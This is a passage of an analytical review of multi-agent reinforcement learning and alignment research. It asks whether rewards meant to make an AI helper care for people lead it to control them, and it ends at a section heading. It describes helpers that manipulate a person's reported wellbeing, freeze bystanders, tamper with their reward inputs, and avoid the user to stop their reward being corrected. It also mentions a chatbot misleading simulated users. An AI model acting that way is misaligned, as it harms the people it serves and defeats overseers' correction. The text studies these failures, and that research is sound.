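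A dislike of inequality can also be wasteful. In *Learning Fairness in Multi-Agent Systems* (Jiang and Lu, 2019), four agents shared a resource that only one could use at a time. Selfish agents kept it in use 96 per cent of the time, while agents with both envy and guilt kept it in use 72 per cent of the time. The shares became more equal, but one agent typically still had the resource 35 per cent of the time and another 4 per cent. Equal shares with no idle time would have given each agent 25 per cent. These figures can't show whether the agents kept each other away from the resource or just left it idle.

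### When equal payoffs are the wrong target

In these games, every agent gets the same reward for the same apple, so a large gap in rewards usually means that someone has taken too much. This isn't true of the man and his helper. *Fairness over Equality*, by Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026), studies agents that earn different amounts for doing the same thing.

One example is a prisoner's dilemma in which one prisoner has a previous conviction that adds five years to any sentence. If he betrays his partner and the partner stays silent, he gets five years and the partner gets three. He behaved worse but has the longer sentence, so the Fehr-Schmidt formula assigns guilt to the partner he betrayed.

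Demir and colleagues then built a version of Harvest with ten agents, five of which earned 0.5 for each apple and five 1.5. The beam removed its target from the game for 25 steps. When the agents disliked inequality, the low-reward agents stopped moving, and the others collected the apples. Demir and colleagues attribute this to the heavy penalty for being behind. If they are right, the failure is closer to giving up than to control.

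They also tried a different fairness reward, based on social value orientation, which penalises an agent according to how far the ratio between its own payoff and the others' average is from a target. When the target was equal shares, agents on high and low rewards fired equally often, but those on high rewards spent more time out of the game. Demir and colleagues conclude that the agents on low rewards were aiming at them, since this reduced the gap in payoffs. The agents on high rewards needn't have done anything wrong, because they would have been ahead even if everyone had collected the same number of apples.

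Demir and colleagues fix this by comparing each agent with its own record. They subtract the lowest running total an agent has had from its current total, then divide by the difference between its highest and lowest totals. An agent at the top of its range scores 1, whether it earns 0.5 or 1.5 for an apple. With this change, agents of both kinds cooperated, and those on high rewards no longer spent more time out of the game. The improved version also gave different agents different weights and let them rely on local estimates of one another's payoffs, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the new scale. Even with all these changes, agents could still affect one another's payoffs, and those payoffs still affected their rewards.

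### Closing the gap on paper

In the games of Hughes and colleagues, the computer gives each agent the others' true rewards, so an agent can't fake them. The helper has no such number for the elderly man. It would have to ask him how he is or infer it from what he does, and it could then reduce the apparent gap between them by changing what he says or does without making him better off.

Suppose the helper again has 10 and a β of 0.6, but the man's 4 is now what he reports. Giving him 3 raised the helper's utility from 6.4 to 7. If the helper talks him into reporting 5 when nothing has changed, its utility is also 7, because it still has all 10. If it gets him to report 10, its utility is 10, which is more than it could reach by any real sharing. The helper might do this by asking only when he has just woken from a nap, or by persuading him that a man of his age shouldn't expect to go out.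 Envy plays no part in this incentive to mislead the man in need.

Researchers have begun to build agents that have to infer payoffs. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, point out that people don't see one another's rewards either. Their agents learn to predict their own reward from what they see and do. Each agent then applies this prediction to what another agent sees and does to estimate what it would have earned in the other's place, and uses the estimate in the usual envy and guilt terms. In Cleanup, groups that disliked inequality and used these estimates produced more than groups that knew the true rewards, and their worst-off member earned more than twice as much.

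Mohamed and colleagues prevent the envy and guilt terms from adjusting the prediction during training, so an agent can't learn to reduce its guilt term simply by overestimating how well others are doing. But the agent's actions can still affect the prediction. An agent that only clears waste may forget what apples are worth, and the researchers have to replay its earlier rewards to prevent this. An agent can also affect what happens to the others. When two agents want different things, the prediction measures what the helper would have enjoyed in the other's place, so a robot that earns reward for a full battery might judge that the man is doing very well in a chair beside the charger.

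The repair by Demir and colleagues has a similar loophole, which works through the man's expectations. Suppose his mornings have ranged from 0 to 10 and today's is a 5, so he scores 0.5. If a new helper had kept him indoors from the start, and his best morning so far were a 5, he would score 1 for the same morning and the helper's guilt would be lower. The helper can't erase a good morning he has already had, but it can prevent a better one that would raise the top of his range.

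No experiment seems to have shown an agent with a dislike of inequality learning to do any of this. Mohamed and colleagues, for instance, studied whether agents cooperate without seeing one another's rewards, and who is worse off as a result. The closest evidence still comes from language models that learned to win high ratings from simulated users, but their reward was approval and involved no comparison of payoffs.

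### Does the shared cause explain these failures?

On the first of the three tests, a directed path runs from the helper's decision through the other agent's payoff to the helper's reward. But this reward also depends on the helper's own payoff, so a helper could throw away what it has to become equal, without affecting the other agent. If this ever happened, the shared-cause view couldn't explain it. The view also doesn't explain why agents with low rewards stopped moving.

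Take apples clearly passes the second test, because the button only lowers the other agent's payoff and agents without the envy term had no reason to press it. The extra time that agents on high rewards spent out of the game also supports this conclusion, though Demir and colleagues inferred the motive from averages. In both cases, an agent controlled another for the sake of its reward.

The third test is whether the failure disappears when designers cut the path. An engineer could cut it for a helper that is behind by setting α to zero, because the helper's reward would then no longer depend on the man's payoff. The helper would have no reason to jam the door. It would still have no reason to help the man until he fell below it, but helping him would no longer reduce its reward.

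A better formula avoids the damage without a cut. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, combine concern for others' rewards with a preference for equal ones. For two agents with positive payoffs x and y, their utility is

u = (wx^ρ + (1 − w)y^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where w is the weight an agent gives itself, and a lower ρ means a stronger preference for equality. With w at 0.5 and ρ at −1, payoffs of 4 and 10 give a utility of 5.7. Spending 1 to destroy 6 of the other's payoff leaves 3 and 4, and utility falls to 3.4. Giving the other 2 more at no cost raises it to 6. For a helper with 10 facing someone with 4, handing over 3 raises utility from 5.7 to 7. As long as w is below 1, the utility rises whenever either agent gains, so lowering someone's payoff can never be worthwhile in itself.

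Wei and colleagues report that their agents collected more than agents with the Fehr-Schmidt terms in both Cleanup and Harvest, and shared it more equally. Their agents also looked ahead to future rewards instead of back at past ones, so the formula may not explain all of the improvement. Whatever explains the results, the formula's arithmetic removes the helper's reason to do damage, even though the other agent's payoff still affects the helper's reward and the helper can still change that payoff. This favours the proxy-specific view, because the Fehr-Schmidt formula went wrong by penalising the gap itself, however the helper closed it.

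The new formula does nothing about false reports. If the man has 4 and says he has 10, the utility of a helper with 10 rises from 5.7 to 10, again without the helper giving anything away. The shared-cause view fits this failure best, since the helper gains by shaping the person it is meant to help, and a fairer formula would not remove that gain. Nobody seems to have observed this failure yet.

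## Is rewarding influence the same as rewarding control?

A helper that dislikes inequality changes the elderly man's payoff to close a gap. Under the influence reward, the helper earns reward just for changing what he does. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, add this reward to whatever an agent already earns:

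r = αe + βc

Here e is the reward from the environment, such as apples eaten; c is the agent's influence on others; and α and β are weights.

### What a signal is worth

To calculate c, the helper compares two predictions of the man's behaviour. One is how he will probably act, given what the helper has just done. The other is how he would act on average across all the actions the helper might have taken, weighted by how likely each was in a situation that looks the same to him.

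Suppose the helper points to the garden or the kitchen, each half the time, and the man follows nine times in ten. When it points to the garden, he goes there with probability 0.9 and to the kitchen with probability 0.1. The other signal reverses these figures, so his average is 0.5 for each. The influence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

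c = 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37

The unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits.

The calculation leaves out what happens to him when he gets there. Suppose the garden path is icy on half of all mornings, and only the helper can see when it is. The right place for him is the garden when the path is clear and the kitchen when it is icy.

| Where the helper points | Influence (nats) | Mornings he goes to the right place |
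|---|---|---|
| The right place | 0.37 | 90% |
| The wrong place | 0.37 | 10% |
| Wherever a coin toss decides | 0.37 | 50% |
| Always the garden | 0 | 50% |

The last row shows a separate fault. A helper that always does the same thing has no influence by this measure, because his behaviour after its signal is the same as his average behaviour. If it steadied him on the step every morning, it would get no reward for doing so.

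Rewarding influence is formally the same as rewarding control, because the average influence over many occasions equals the mutual information between the two agents' actions. Jaques and colleagues therefore describe the reward as giving one agent empowerment over the other's actions.

### Apples, messages and a box

Jaques and colleagues trained groups of five agents on Cleanup and Harvest, the apple games that Hughes and colleagues had used to test inequity aversion. In the basic version, the influencers are separate from the agents they influence. The influencers act first, because the causal graph would contain a loop if two agents each responded to the other's action at the same moment. The best results came with one influencer in Cleanup and three in Harvest.

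Two later versions drop this separation by measuring each agent's effect on what the others do at the next step. In one, agents send each other simple symbols and earn the influence reward for the effect of their messages. In the other, each agent learns to predict the others' actions and estimates its own influence from those predictions.

| What the agents earn reward for | Group's final reward in Cleanup | Group's final reward in Harvest |
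|---|---|---|
| Their own apples only | 89 | 485 |
| Apples and equality (Hughes and colleagues) | 275 | 750 |
| Apples and influence, basic version | 190 | 1,073 |
| Apples and influence, through messages | 166 | 951 |
| Apples and influence, from predictions | 392 | 588 |

All three versions did better than agents that wanted only apples, but none beat inequity aversion in both games. The influence reward has the practical advantage that agents don't need to see one another's rewards. In the basic version, it also helped more than just letting agents see the influencers' actions. Jaques and colleagues ran each version five times at its best settings. They left out Harvest runs in which one agent never learned to collect apples, because the group's total looks better with one fewer competitor.

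A smaller test looks more like care. One agent is trapped in a box, and another can open the box or keep eating from an endless supply of apples. After training had settled, an agent rewarded only for apples never opened the box. With the influence reward, the agent opened it in 88 per cent of trials, usually within the first few steps, and its influence score jumped when it did. This is much like unlocking the garden door for the man. But the agent had no harmful way to gain influence, so the test can't show whether it would have preferred helping to harming.

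### Why being influenced paid

Jaques and colleagues attribute these results largely to information passing between agents. In one Cleanup run, the influencer moved only when going after an apple. Other agents that couldn't see the apples learned to read its movements and changed their plans accordingly.

They make a stronger argument for messages. The listener learns how to act only from the apples it collects, so it should respond to a message only if doing so gets it more apples. A speaker that lied would gradually lose influence. Across 100 combinations of settings and random seeds, the agents most influenced by messages also tended to collect the most reward, with a correlation of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. This fits the argument but doesn't prove it, because an agent that learns well may be better at both reading messages and finding apples.

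The agents also had interests in common, because in both games every agent does better when more agents cooperate, even an agent that others are exploiting. Jaques and colleagues cite a result by the economists Crawford and Sobel that messages with no direct effect on payoffs carry less information as the interests of the two sides diverge. They also acknowledge that an agent may benefit from lying when agents meet only once, and that it may be able to influence others through its actions without cooperating with them.

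The man lives with his helper, so he could in principle learn to ignore bad advice. But the agents in the games had millions of steps to learn this, and he might break a hip the first time he follows bad advice. The simulated users who were told their tickets were booked had no chance to learn it.

A helper can also gain influence over him while telling him only the truth. Suppose he has to leave the hall by one of two doors, and each morning the helper locks one at random and tells him which is open. The message is useful and he follows it every time, so the helper's influence is ln 2, or 0.69 nats, the maximum for two equally likely choices. If the helper left both doors open, it would have nothing to tell him. The message version gives the helper no reason to lock a door, because it rewards influence only through messages. The other two versions reward influence through actions, so locking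 doors could increase the helper's reward.

### In the doorway again

Later work rewards influence over where another agent ends up instead of what it does. Du, Ye and colleagues (2023), in *Situation-Dependent Causal Influence-Based Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, describe this as one agent's ability to "take control of" another. (A different Du co-wrote *Assistance via Empowerment*.) Their method treats the first agent's action as if it were chosen at random, and calculates the mutual information between that action and the other agent's next state.

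The reward therefore depends on the situation, not on which action the agent takes. In their example, a robot that is close to a second robot and in its path strongly influences it, whatever the first robot does next. By this measure, a helper that always steadies the man can score well, because the calculation includes the possibility that it might not steady him. But it also scores well for standing in the garden doorway, whether it then steps aside or blocks him.

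Du and colleagues tested eight versions of three tasks, in which agents hunted prey, spread out to landmarks or formed a line. Their agents did better in all eight than agents with the reward from Jaques and colleagues, and better than agents with no influence reward. The researchers say the method leads agents to states where they can affect others positively, but the influence term is the same for good and bad effects. In these tasks, all the agents shared one team reward, so an agent that hindered a teammate lowered its own score. The influence term also had a small weight. Of five weights from 0 to 0.5 compared on one task, 0.01 worked best.

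A similar term can also serve a hostile agent. In *New And Surprising Ways to Be Mean*, Guckelsberger, Salge and Togelius (2018) designed an opponent for a dungeon game that tried to raise its own empowerment and lower the player's. They also gave a small positive weight to its influence on what the player would perceive, so that the opponent would stay within reach of the player. The opponent pushed the player into lava. When they let it heal the player, it healed just enough to keep the player alive, but not enough for the player to escape. Guckelsberger and colleagues attribute the healing to the opponent's own empowerment, which is higher while it has someone to control. In another level, the influence term was highest on and around the triggers for turrets that could shoot the player.

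The opponent calculated its moves in a small grid and learned nothing, so its behavior demonstrates what the formula implies. It harmed the player because the formula gave the player's empowerment a negative weight. In their earlier work, the same approach produced a companion when the aim was to raise the player's empowerment instead. Influence kept the opponent close enough to do harm, much as it kept teammates close enough to help in the tasks of Du and colleagues.

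### Changing what counts

Jaques and colleagues suggest that agents might develop a form of empathy by simulating how their actions affect another agent's expected reward. In *PIMAEX*, Kölle, Tochtermann and colleagues (2025) built a reward with a term of this kind and a simpler term that multiplies an agent's influence on another by the reward the other agent then receives. If the man receives a reward of 1 when the helper's signal leads him to food and −1 when it leads him into a trap, the helper now earns 0.37 from the simpler term in the first case and −0.37 in the second.

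Kölle and colleagues compared these terms in a game where four agents could consume their own supplies or give up reward to increase everyone's production. Agents with the multiplied term earned the most, followed by those with the other influence terms, then those with only a novelty bonus. Agents with plain influence explored the most, which the researchers had not expected. These results come from one simple game with three random seeds.

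The multiplied term stops the helper from gaining reward by leading him into a trap, but it gives the helper a reason to make him depend on it. The helper gets a reward of 0.37 for his good morning if he has come to rely on its pointing to make up his mind, but nothing for the same morning if he would have gone to the garden anyway, because its influence is then zero. The helper also needs to know how good his morning was, and anything it used to measure that could give it a further reason to shape him.

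*Wanting to be Understood* (2025) rewards each agent for being influenced as well as for influencing. This seems closer to care because a helper that ignored the man would lose part of its reward, but one that left the room whenever he called would still be rewarded for being strongly influenced by him.

A larger change is to use the empowerment objective, which rewards the helper for the man's control over his own future. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* contrasts this with the influence reward, and the two-door example shows how much they can differ. When the helper locks one door at random, its influence is 0.69 nats (1 bit) and the man's empowerment is zero. These values swap when it leaves both doors open and keeps quiet.

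The paper compares maximising one's own empowerment with maximising another's, using two motorised pendulums whose tips are joined by an elastic cord. When each pendulum maximised its own empowerment and one was much stronger, the stronger one tended to swing upright and hold the weaker one down through the cord. When one maximised the other's empowerment instead, the other could sometimes get upright even when its own motor was too weak to lift it.

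In a simulated flock of 100, all the others maximised the empowerment of a single leader. The leader gained empowerment and flew in the opposite direction to the rest, which lined up with one another and gave up their own freedom to turn. As the shared-cause view says, the helpers still had an incentive to shape the measured state, but the leader they were meant to help gained control instead of losing it. The simulation gave the leader no preferred destination, so it does not show whether the leader had any use for that control.

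### Does influence belong with the other three?

There is some reason to count influence as a care proxy. Jaques and colleagues present it as a social motivation, compare it with inequity aversion, and call opening the box prosocial. If it is one, it is the clearest case of the shared cause, because it rewards control directly, while the other proxies do so through someone's options, apparent goals or payoff.

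But on another reading, including influence rewards among the examples makes the claim trivially true. The shared-cause view is interesting because, if it is right, designers who try to measure someone's good end up rewarding control over that person. Jaques and colleagues deliberately rewarded one agent's effect on another to get agents to coordinate, not to measure how well the other was doing, so finding that their reward favours control tells us nothing new.

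The three tests support this second reading. A path does run from the helper's decision through the man's behaviour to the helper's reward. But the influence reward improved the group's results in the main experiments, so there is no failure there to trace to that path. Cutting the path wouldn't help either, because an influence reward is always zero when influence doesn't count, and the helper could no longer earn it by helping. A recommender, by contrast, can still earn predicted clicks when its influence on the user no longer counts.

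It therefore seems better to judge the shared-cause view on the other three proxies. The influence experiments are still relevant, because they count against the claim that rewarding control is enough to cause harm. Jaques and colleagues rewarded control directly, and the groups collected more apples. In the message version, this was probably because listeners could ignore any message that didn't help them, whereas a man who needs the helper's arm to get down the step is less free to refuse it.

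## Do explanations specific to each objective account for more?

The influence experiments give supporters of the proxy-specific view a strong argument. The games where the helper did good and the games where it did harm all had a path from the helper's decision through the other agent to the reward, so the path alone can't explain why the helper did harm in only some of them.

The known repairs support the same conclusion. A longer horizon stopped the helper from blocking the dead end, and the fairness formula from Wei and colleagues removes the reason to lower a better-off agent's payoff. But neither repair removes the path through which the helper controls the helped agent.

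If each proxy has its own fault, it should be possible to say what kind of fault it is.

### Four ways for a measure to go wrong

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways that optimising a measure can break its connection with the goal behind it.

In *regressional* Goodhart, the measure equals the goal plus some random error, so choosing high scores also means choosing large errors. Suppose the helper scores the man's mornings, its errors vary as much as the mornings do, and both follow a bell curve. A morning that scores 4 points above average is then expected to be only 2 points better than average, because error accounts for the other half. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Every inexact measure has this fault, but it is mild here because a higher score still tends to mean a better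 morning.

In *extremal* Goodhart, optimisation leads to situations where the measure and the goal are no longer related in the usual way. For example, one more place to go may be worth a lot to a man who has two but nothing to a man who has fifty. This can happen because the designer fitted a simple rule to ordinary cases and it works badly elsewhere, or because the relationship itself changes, as when wind too strong for an instrument makes its readings too low.

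*Causal* Goodhart comes from acting on the measure, or on something that connects it to the goal. For example, a teacher who alters her pupils' marks raises their average without teaching them anything.

In *adversarial* Goodhart, another agent with its own aims exploits the measure. One version is the cobra effect, named after a story in which the British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people began breeding cobras for the money. In Manheim and Garrabrant's model, an authority gives an agent a reason to raise the measure, and the agent raises it through another cause that the authority overlooked.

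Nobody seems to have sorted the failures of care proxies into these types, so the assignments below are a reconstruction.

| Failure | Likeliest type | Why someone might disagree |
|---|---|---|
| A helper with a short horizon blocks the dead end | Extremal, because a short count works in an open room but not beside a corridor | The helper itself blocks the way, which suggests causal |
| A helper uses an armchair to make the man turn left | Causal, because his turn connects his wish to the inferred goal | The helper is pursuing its own reward, which suggests adversarial |
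| An agent avoids both parents so that neither can name its goal | Causal, because it keeps their answers out of the measure | As above |
| A chatbot encourages users who want to gamble | Regressional, because ratings reflect pleasantness as well as good advice | These users' ratings may never have tracked good advice |
| An envious helper lowers a better-off agent's payoff | Extremal, because the gap shrinks when the other agent gains only while that agent is behind | The formula shows this from the start, so no relationship has broken down |

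Influence isn't in the table because the influence reward was never a measure of anyone's good.

Researchers also disagree about the types. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of language models optimised against a learned measure of quality, treats causal Goodhart as a generalisation of regressional Goodhart. For example, if informative answers tend to be long, the learned measure may reward length, and the model will write longer answers that are no better. The study uses "adversarial Goodhart" only for systems that actively manipulate their measure, and the models it tested were too weak to do this. The later chatbot that talked simulated users out of their trips may be an example of adversarial Goodhart.

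Manheim and Garrabrant acknowledge that the types often occur together, and that a teacher who alters marks is a causal case if she set the target herself but a different case if someone else set it. A helper always works to its designer's target, so whenever it raises its reward in a way the designer overlooked, the failure fits their description of the cobra effect. The example of the girl who gave her brother too much water fits it too. This weakens the proxy-specific view, because a single type covers most of the cases in the table. But the cobra effect explains only why the helper was trying to raise the measure, and an engineer would still need one of the other types to explain how the measure failed.

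### The other person in the house

In all these cases, the harm falls on the agent whose state the helper's reward depends on. Yang and colleagues, who gave the example of the two locked rooms, studied harm to someone else. They also trained helpers on two of the four objectives in the same layouts, so their study is the most direct comparison available.

Each layout was a five-by-five grid containing a helper and two simulated people. The helper was meant to assist one of them, the user, and the other was a bystander. If the elderly man is the user, the bystander might be a sister who shares his house. Each person planned a route to a goal and earned a reward for reaching it, whether or not the other person succeeded.

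One helper earned reward for the user's empowerment, estimated three steps ahead, and the other for getting the user to the goal. Yang and colleagues call the second objective goal inference, but according to an appendix the helper could observe the user's goal, so it probably had little to infer. They counted the bystander as disempowered if she had less empowerment with the trained helper than with one that acted at random.

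They generated 400 layouts, a hundred for each of four levels of capability. The table gives the share of layouts in which the helper disempowered the bystander. (The caption of the original table says "user", but the text makes clear that it means the bystander.)

| What the helper can do | Rewarded for the user's empowerment | Rewarded for the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
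| Push and pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box, without having a body in the grid | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The choice of reward made no significant difference when the helper could move only adjacent boxes, but it made a large difference when the helper could move any box.

Yang and colleagues then looked at the layouts with the most disempowerment and found that the harm arose in different ways. A helper that could only push boxes moved them towards the bystander's goal, couldn't pull them back, and stood on her goal for the rest of the episode. It did this under the empowerment reward but not under the goal reward. A helper that could also pull boxes sometimes built a narrow gap and stood in it until the user came that way. In another layout, the bystander began trapped in a corner behind a box. The helper could have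 moved the box at any time but learned to leave it there, because the user's goal never appeared in that corner and freeing the bystander brought no reward.

The helper with the power to freeze the bystander used it repeatedly when she tried to move near the user. Yang and colleagues suggest that, under the goal reward, the helper treated her movements as noise that interfered with the user's goal, and froze her to remove it. The empowerment calculation assumes that she moves at random, so they think the helper had less reason to stop her. They didn't test this explanation. If it is right, the bystander was safer under the empowerment reward only because of a simplification in the calculation, and a more realistic model of her might bring the freezing back. The fall from 31 to 27 per cent could easily be chance. The figures therefore show that the power to freeze her made things much worse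 under the goal reward, but not that it made them better under the empowerment reward.

Greater capability didn't always lead to more harm. Under the empowerment reward, the rate of harm to the bystander fell from 56 to 31 per cent when the helper could move any box. Yang and colleagues think this is because the helper had more ways to help the user and so was less likely to get in the bystander's way by accident. This is slight evidence against the prediction that more capable helpers will fail more often. But the helper had gained reach, not skill at finding tricks, and the study didn't count harm to the user.

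These rates don't measure how often a helper would harm someone in a real house. The layout generator was designed to start the user in a cramped spot next to boxes, and the simulated people never changed their behaviour when blocked.

Yang and colleagues also tried rewarding the helper for the sum of both people's empowerment. They generated 110 further layouts, and in 106 of them a helper rewarded only for the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander. In 52 per cent of those 106, the bystander had more empowerment when the helper was rewarded for both people's empowerment than when it was rewarded only for the user's. There was no significant difference in the rest. The bystander's reward also rose, but the user's fell significantly. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much each person should count, and counting them equally is only one option. With several bystanders, the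 helper would also need to know what each of them could do.

Control over the helped agent doesn't explain these results. The measured state describes only the user, and the harm falls on the sister. Leaving her in the corner was neglect, and the helper gained nothing from her being there. Freezing her was control, since her movements affected the user's progress and therefore the helper's reward, but the shared-cause view concerns control over the user. A defender could extend the view to control over anything that affects the measured state, but it would then apply to the boxes as well as the sister and would no longer be a claim about care.

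A better explanation is that the reward left out the bystander's empowerment. According to *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024), Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's *Consequences of Misaligned AI* argues more generally that leaving some of our preferences out of an AI's goal can be catastrophic when the AI makes the fullest use of its resources. Adding the bystander's empowerment to the reward helped in about half the layouts without cutting any path. It also made her part of the measured state, so the helper could now gain by shaping her too.

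### A photograph in front of the camera

A helper can also increase its reward without changing anyone. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) studies agents that interfere with the process that produces their reward. An agent can change the reward function itself or feed it false information.

In one of their grids, an agent is meant to collect diamonds, but its reward function initially favours rocks. If the agent visits the user, the user corrects the function. The agent can also step on squares that switch the value of rocks or diamonds between −1 and 1. An agent that simply maximises its reward sets both values to 1 and collects everything. In another grid, an agent can add fake diamonds to what it sees, as if taping small pictures to its camera. It covers its whole view with them and goes to the goal area, where the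 reward function counts the fakes.

The elderly man's helper could do something similar by holding a photograph of an open garden door in front of the camera used to count his options. The count would rise, but his situation would stay the same. An engineer could prevent this by securing the camera, without considering the helper's influence on the man.

Propping open the doors of rooms he never uses is a different fault. The camera correctly records that he can reach more places, but that is the wrong thing to count. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) use the title phrase for behaviour like this, which meets the literal terms of an objective without achieving what the designer wanted.

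Tampering overlaps with control over the helped agent when a person is part of the measuring process. Everitt and colleagues mention a hypothesis that social media algorithms influence their users' emotions to get more likes. They count this as tampering if the hypothesis is true and the algorithms are meant to provide useful content. By the same reasoning, a helper that waits until the man is drowsy to ask whether he is content is tampering with its reward through him.

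Tampering explains too few of the failures to be a general cause. The short-horizon helper in the dead end had a correct count of the options it was rewarded for, and the envious agents in Take apples saw the other agent's true rewards, so securing the measurements would have changed nothing in either case.

The difference is clearer in one repair that Everitt and colleagues discuss, where the agent judges all its plans by its current reward function. Changing the function would then not in itself make a plan look better. A helper built this way could still prop open useless doors, and it might also avoid the man. If the agent takes into account that its later actions will follow whatever function it has by then, it has a reason to protect the present one. In the first grid, such an agent keeps away from the user and goes on collecting rocks, while a version that doesn't take this into account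 collects the diamonds as intended. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that even if tampering is prevented, designers still have to find a good reward function.

### A helper that doesn't believe him

The other general explanation is that the helper has a wrong model of the person. Suppose the helper assigns a probability of 0.2 to the man wanting the garden, and he tells it that he does. He is in fact fairly clear about such things, and would say "garden" nine times in ten if he wanted the garden and one time in ten if he wanted the kitchen. A helper using these figures would raise the probability that he wants the garden to 0.69 and take him there. But this helper's designer assumed that elderly people are easily confused, and set the figures at six in ten and five in ten. The probability rises only to 0.23, so the helper takes him to the kitchen.

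Everitt and colleagues explain why such a mistake is hard to correct. The helper never observes what the person it helps really wants, so it can't check its assumptions about how his words relate to his wishes. The designer has to supply those assumptions. If they are wrong, the helper may dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative.

Making the man's goal impossible to influence wouldn't fix the misreading. Such misreading is probably the main danger for the designs that do best on the shared-cause view, in which the helper treats his behaviour as evidence about a fixed goal.

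Maier, Maier and David (2025) give a broader version of this explanation in *Take Goodhart Seriously*. They argue that a trained system will almost certainly fall short of its objective, even if the objective is perfect, partly because it learns from limited data. Their example is a vision system that learned to associate insects with foliage and may fail to recognise an insect against another background.

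Like tampering, a wrong model of the person explains only some of the failures. The agent that avoided both parents knew what they would say. The helper in the study by Yang and colleagues could apparently see the user's goal, yet it disempowered the bystander in 96 per cent of layouts when it could freeze her.

### Is this just Goodhart's law?

A sceptic could agree that helpers learn to shape people but say the shared-cause view adds nothing, because it is just Goodhart's law applied to measures of people.

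*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives the sceptic some support, although it isn't about care. It considers fixed objectives that score outcomes, whether a designer wrote them or trained them on human choices. It proves that, under certain conditions, pursuing almost any such objective leads to catastrophe if the agent is capable enough.

They illustrate the idea with two robots. One acts at random, falls over and does little harm. The other is superintelligent and has a random objective, so it rearranges the world, perhaps beyond recognition. A designer's objective is better than a random one because it contains information about what people want. But under the theorem's conditions, a safe objective would need more of this information than anyone could practically supply.

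Marklund and colleagues' model contains no helped agent. If their theorem applies, a reward for the man's options would fail for the same reason as a reward for diamonds, even though only the first concerns a person. But the theorem is about extremely capable agents, and they also show that limiting an agent's capability by the right amount can produce valuable outcomes. The theorem therefore doesn't explain why a simple agent in a small grid blocked a corridor.

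Optimising a measure doesn't always do harm. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure too far is useless for the real goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They prove that the outcome depends on the tail of the distribution of discrepancies between the measure and the goal, which is roughly how rare very large discrepancies are. When these are not rare enough, optimisation can be counterproductive.

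The law doesn't explain where the large discrepancies come from. On the shared-cause view, they come from the helper's power over the person. Clearing an icy path takes effort and can improve the man's morning only so much, while a little persuasion might raise his reported contentment to the top of the scale. This claim about people and helpers could be false.

Maier and colleagues think the harmful form of the law is the plausible default under strong optimisation, because designers can't show that their own objectives meet the conditions for a better outcome. That is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't show how often the harmful form occurs. Karwowski and colleagues found it in only a minority of their simulations.

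A general cause can also work through several different triggers. *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) describes how hospitals in England's health service responded to targets for emergency department waiting times in the 2000s. Some made patients wait outside in ambulances, put stretchers in hallways and called them beds, or cancelled operations to free staff for the emergency department. According to official figures, hospitals saw 90 per cent of patients in under four hours, but in a survey only 69 per cent of patients said they had been seen that quickly.

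Even if inspectors understood how each of these tricks worked and banned them all, the target would still give hospitals a reason to look for another. This supports the idea of a general cause, but it also supports the sceptic, because the tricks are of different kinds. Keeping patients in ambulances is control over the people the target was meant to help, renaming stretchers is tampering with the measure, and cancelling operations harms bystanders. The only cause they share is the target, as Goodhart's law would suggest.

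### Where the predictions differ

The shared-cause view makes predictions about objectives that nobody has tried. Suppose a designer rewards the helper for keeping the man calm, as measured by a wristband. The view predicts that a capable helper will learn to keep him away from anything exciting, perhaps including his garden. Now suppose the helper is rewarded instead for a prediction of his calmness. A separate model makes this prediction from records that predate the helper, and never updates it in response to what the helper does to him. Even if the prediction is no more accurate than the wristband, the helper should have no reason to manage his moods. Goodhart's law alone gives no reason to expect two equally inaccurate measures to lead to different behavior.

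On the proxy-specific view, we can predict little about a new objective before examining its formula. After that, the predictions can be more precise than those of the shared-cause view. Anyone who worked through the Fehr–Schmidt formula could have predicted that an envious agent would remove another's apples, and roughly how much of its own reward it would give up to do so, which the shared-cause view doesn't estimate.

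| What the designers do | Shared-cause prediction | Proxy-specific prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the formula but leave the path | A more capable helper finds another way to gain by shaping the person | The failure stops |
| Cut the path but leave the formula | The helper stops shaping the person for reward | The failure continues if the formula counts the wrong thing |

The evidence on correcting the formula is mixed. The booking chatbot fits the shared-cause prediction because it found a new trick when filtering stopped its lies. However, the filter changed its training data, not its reward. The blocked corridor fits the proxy-specific prediction, but the leader there could not be persuaded. A fairer test would correct a formula, use a helped agent that can be persuaded, and then train increasingly capable helpers to see whether the failure returned. Nobody seems to have done this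 with any of the four proxies.

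## Can a helper be kept from shaping people and still help them?

A physiotherapist who teaches an elderly man to trust his bad knee changes what he can do, what he believes about himself and probably what he wants. A robot that did the same would be shaping him. So would a robot that only unlocked the garden door, if its reward counted open doors. This is the hardest objection to the shared-cause view, because the influence that causes the failures on that view is also how the robot helps him.

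Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, point out that changing people for the better may be the main reason to build a teaching assistant or a therapy chatbot. So an engineer has to remove some of the reward for changing the person being helped and keep the rest. If one way of doing that worked for all four care proxies, it would be good evidence that they share a fault.

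### Closing the gap from the other end

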